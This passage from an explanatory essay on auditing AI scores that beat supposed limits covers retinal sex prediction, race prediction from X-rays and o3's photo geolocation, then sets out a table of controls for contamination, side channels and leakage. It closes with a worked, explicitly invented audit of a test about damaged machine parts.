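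Poplin and colleagues tested the networks on 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 patients of EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. The AUC was 0.97 in both groups. No EyePACS patient was in both the training and test data, and the EyePACS clinics used several makes of camera, so neither duplicate patients nor the quirks of one camera can explain the result. But the training data came from the same two organisations, so the test couldn't show how well the networks would do elsewhere.

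Other teams got lower scores, though still far above chance. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 86.5% accuracy on their own data and 78.6% on 252 photographs from another hospital. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of 0.80 on a mixed group of eye patients. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, say they reproduced the original finding, with 82.9% accuracy. If a network's scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, 82.9% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91.

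Dieck and colleagues also mention a whimsical theory that the networks were picking up traces of mascara. Make-up can mislead such models. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that predicts low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye. Adding eyeliner to a picture made the network more likely to predict low haemoglobin, probably because the condition is common in women of reproductive age.

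For the retina, the evidence suggests that the network used anatomy to predict sex. Dieck and colleagues covered small parts of 120 photographs with grey squares and measured how the network's prediction changed. In 80% of the photographs, covering the area around the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye, had a strong effect, and mascara seems unlikely to show up just there. They then found that the angles between the vessels at the disc differ between the sexes.

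People can also learn to see the sex difference in retinal images. *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (Bownds, 2023) quotes a study by Delavari and colleagues in which 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than non-experts until they were taught the relevant features, after which their scores rose significantly. In an online quiz by Dieck and colleagues, people who had read a short tutorial averaged only 54%, but the best reached about 70%.

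It is still unclear what else the networks use. A statistical model based on measured features of the vessels, disc and colouring reached an AUC of 0.78, well below the networks. Lang and colleagues found that their network associated clearly visible vessels behind the retina with men, though earlier research suggested the opposite. They think this may reflect a peculiarity of the dataset, such as how many of the men and women were short-sighted. A 2026 Japanese study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features as elusive.

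### Race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from datasets they had not trained on, although radiologists had widely believed that it was almost impossible to identify a patient's race from a medical image.

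The researchers checked whether something simpler could explain how the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses alone with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. The networks still scored about 0.94 on X-rays with no abnormal findings, and they did well when trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. Clipping the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density had little effect.

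The information also seemed to be everywhere in the image. Networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They even did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. But a network trained on data in which each race had the same mix of diseases scored clearly lower, at 0.75. Perhaps disease patterns had helped more than the other checks suggested, or perhaps balancing the data left too few images to learn from.

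Gichoya and colleagues could not find the mechanism, and later researchers have looked for it in how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites evidence that the patient's position during the X-ray contributes a lot. Hospitals often X-ray very sick patients in bed, from the front, and others standing, from behind. A network trained at a single hospital can still use this clue. Lang and colleagues asked a panel of experts about three cues that a race classifier used. The panel judged two to be likely confounders, including the height of the collarbones, which depends on the patient's position.

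Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *RadDiff* and conclude that non-biological confounders largely explain the networks' success. They had an AI system describe how X-rays that a classifier confidently labelled White differed from those it labelled Asian. Many of the differences involved medical devices, such as how far down a breathing tube reached. But the researchers did not test whether the classifier used these differences. Many patients have no such device, so devices alone can hardly explain AUCs above 0.9.

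The dispute is about whether the information comes from patients' bodies or from how staff took the pictures. Either way, it is in the images, so the networks could do the task without another source of information, and the belief that the task was impossible was wrong.

A network that can learn to predict race won't necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Sutariya and Petersen froze networks trained only to diagnose disease, then trained a small extra component to predict race from their internal representations. The component reached an AUC of only 0.64, or 0.62 on another hospital's images. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected the diagnoses.

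### A location from rocks or muddy water

In 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's o3 had identified a Californian beach from a photograph showing little more than sand, waves and a grey sky. Sceptics suspected a side channel. A photo file can contain the GPS coordinates of where the photo was taken, and earlier conversations or Piper's IP address might also have revealed where she lived.

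In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tested whether an AI could work out where pictures were taken. He used screenshots, which don't contain the original file's location data, and flipped them horizontally to make them harder to match with known images. Apart from one picture from Google Street View, they were old private photographs that had never been online. Only one of the pictures showed a place within a thousand miles of where he was living.

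Given a picture of a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, o3 named the right region, and its more precise guess was about 110 miles off. It correctly placed a picture of rocks and a home-made flag near Gorak Shep in Nepal. It failed on a student's room and a close-up of a lawn. For a brown rectangle of river water, its fourth guess, the Mekong, was correct.

The failures are good evidence against a side channel. Location data would have worked as well for the lawn as for the mountain, but a model that relies on the picture should do worse when the picture shows less. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* describes a reader's test of ten other photographs that fits this pattern. Four guesses were within about 3 km, mostly at tourist sights, but four others were off by 760 to 10,500 km.

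Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, tried planting false coordinates in the files. According to Willison, in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 read one set of coordinates and rejected them because they pointed to Bangkok and the scene looked like coffee country in the Andes. This shows that o3 could locate the scene without correct coordinates, but it might still use correct ones, since they would agree with the picture. Removing the coordinates is a better way to test how well a model does from the picture alone.

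Patterson also played five rounds against o3 and narrowly lost. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson as saying that a web search probably helped o3 in one round, in Austria. A rematch without web access would be fairer to Patterson.

People still disagree about how remarkable o3's ability to locate pictures is. One reader argued that a flag planted among bare rocks would make anyone think of Everest. Alexander replied that o3 had reasoned about the right trail, not just the mountain. Others suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on this kind of task, although older models without such reasoning training did almost as well on one benchmark. Some expert players can also work out where a picture was taken when everyone else finds it impossible.

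### Impossible for whom?

A proved bound, such as the one for a random 128-bit flag, applies to every possible method. If a model beats the bound by more than chance can explain, one of the bound's assumptions is false. For example, the model may have had another source of information about the answer. An auditor can list these assumptions and check them.

An expert who says that something can't be done is usually reporting that nobody has done it yet. This helps in deciding what to audit, but a better method might still succeed. The photographs could have contained information about sex even though the ophthalmologists couldn't find it, and a dataset can have a leak that a weak predictor misses.

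An auditor who can only guess how much an input reveals can often remove it and calculate the highest expected score without it. For example, nobody knows how much a photograph of muddy water reveals about its location. But if the auditor picks one of four rivers at random and replaces the photograph with a plain rectangle that is always the same colour, the highest expected accuracy is 25%.

### Telling six explanations apart

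After confirming that the excess isn't luck, the auditor looks for its cause. The table lists a control for each of the six explanations.

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty bound | Recheck the answer key and the chance level, and score a program that always gives the same answer | The excess disappears when the bound is corrected |
| General knowledge | Write new questions, some about real facts and some about invented ones | The excess remains for real facts and disappears for invented ones |
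| Artefact | Write new questions in the old style, then have other people reword them without changing their meaning | The excess remains in the old style and shrinks after rewording |
| Contamination | Write new questions by the same method and of the same difficulty | The excess remains on the old questions and disappears on the new ones |
| Label leakage | Retrain without the suspect feature, or with related records kept on one side of the split | The score falls by more than it does after removing the same amount of other data |
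| Side channel | Rerun the same questions with the suspected route closed, for example without file data or internet access | The score falls although the model and the questions are the same |

The auditor should reword new questions, because rewording old ones can also disrupt a memorised answer. Often several explanations are partly right, and the auditor can then use the controls to estimate how much each contributes.

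### An invented audit from start to finish

In this invented example, a company tests a model on 1,000 questions about photographs of damaged machine parts. Each question describes the machine and offers four possible kinds of damage. The model gets 80% right with the photographs and 60% without them.

**Bounds.** The stated inputs are the photograph, the text, the options and general engineering knowledge, and the model has no tools. An expert could identify nearly all the damage from the photographs, so these inputs could have produced the 80% score. If the text and options give nothing away, as the designers claim, a model without the photographs could expect to score at most 25%. On 1,000 questions, a guesser would have less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of reaching 60%.

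**File data.** The auditor saves the photographs under random names and removes any hidden data. The score stays at 80%, which makes a side channel through the files unlikely. The files can't explain the 60%, because the model got that score without them.

**Shuffled options.** The correct option is in third place in 34% of the questions, so the real chance level was 34%. Shuffling the options lowers this to 25%, and the model's score without photographs falls to 55%. The position clue is enough to explain this drop. A model that knows the answers to 40% of the questions would score about 60% on the original test if it guessed the third option for the rest, and 55% by guessing after the options are shuffled.

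The test's writers produce 500 new, unpublished questions by the same method. Without photographs, the model gets 42% of these right, 13 points less than on the old ones. The new questions might be harder, so the auditor also tests an older model whose training ended before the test came out. Its score falls by only 2 points, from 43% to 41%. The other 11 points of the first model's drop (give or take about 7.5) are probably due to contamination.

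**Reworded options.** Other writers give all the options in the new questions the same length and level of detail without changing their meaning. The score without photographs falls from 42% to 31%, so about 11 points came from the original wording. Engineers who have never seen the test get 32% on the same questions without photographs. The remaining six points above chance therefore probably come from general knowledge, such as which parts tend to rust. As with the Vietnamese school exams, a good candidate should be able to answer some questions this way.

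The table shows the scores with and without photographs.

| Questions | With photographs | Without photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Published test | 80% | 60% |
| Published test, options shuffled | 78% | 55% |
| New questions, options shuffled | 72% | 42% |
| New questions, options shuffled and reworded | 66% | 31% |

**Swapped photographs.** The auditor still has to check whether the model uses the photographs. In the published test, 300 questions can be paired so that the two questions in each pair have the same four options but different correct answers. The auditor swaps the photographs within each pair. The model then gives the answer that fits the new photograph 58% of the time and the answer that fits the original 27% of the time. If it had ignored the photographs, those figures would have been about 15% and 55%. So the model uses the photographs, but not always.

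The table of scores supports this. In every row, adding the photographs lets the model answer about half of the questions it gets wrong without them. This adds 20 of the remaining 40 points on the published test and 35 of 69 on the reworded questions. The model seems to read photographs equally well throughout, and only the help it gets from other sources changes.

Contamination adds less to the main score, which includes photographs, than to the score without them, because the model can answer many of the leaked questions from the photographs anyway. The main score is only 6 points lower on the new questions than on the published ones, while the score without photographs is 13 points lower.

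Label leakage is the one explanation the auditor can't test, because testing it would require retraining the model. It also matters less here because the company is testing a general model on new questions, not one trained on the company's own maintenance records.

### What to report

An audit report should let readers check the conclusion and redo the calculation with different assumptions. The main entries for the invented audit would be as follows.

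| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stated inputs | Photograph, text, options and general engineering knowledge, with no tools |
| Ceiling with photographs | Close to 100%, according to experts |
| Ceiling without photographs | Unknown, but probably at least 32%, the engineers' score on reworded questions |
| Chance level | 34% as published and exactly 25% after shuffling |
| Controls | File data removed, options shuffled, new questions, options reworded, photographs swapped |
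| False positive rate | About 0.2% for the contamination finding, or at most 1% after allowing for five comparisons |
| Corrected score | 66%, with a 95% interval of 62 to 70% |

The auditor should report whether each ceiling is proved, estimated from data or based on expert opinion. Here only the chance level after shuffling is proved. The auditor should also list controls that changed nothing, such as removing the file data. These controls rule out explanations, and readers need the total number of comparisons to judge the false positive rate. The auditor should state that this rate assumes the old and new questions differ in difficulty by the same amount for both models.

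The corrected score is the one the model got on new questions with shuffled and reworded options. Subtracting the 60% it scored without photographs from the original 80% would give 20%, which is far too low, because the model can read many of the photographs in questions that it could also answer without them. If nobody had written new questions, the auditor would have no good basis for a corrected score, and would do better to publish the 80% and the 60% together and explain that part of the 80% doesn't depend on the photographs.
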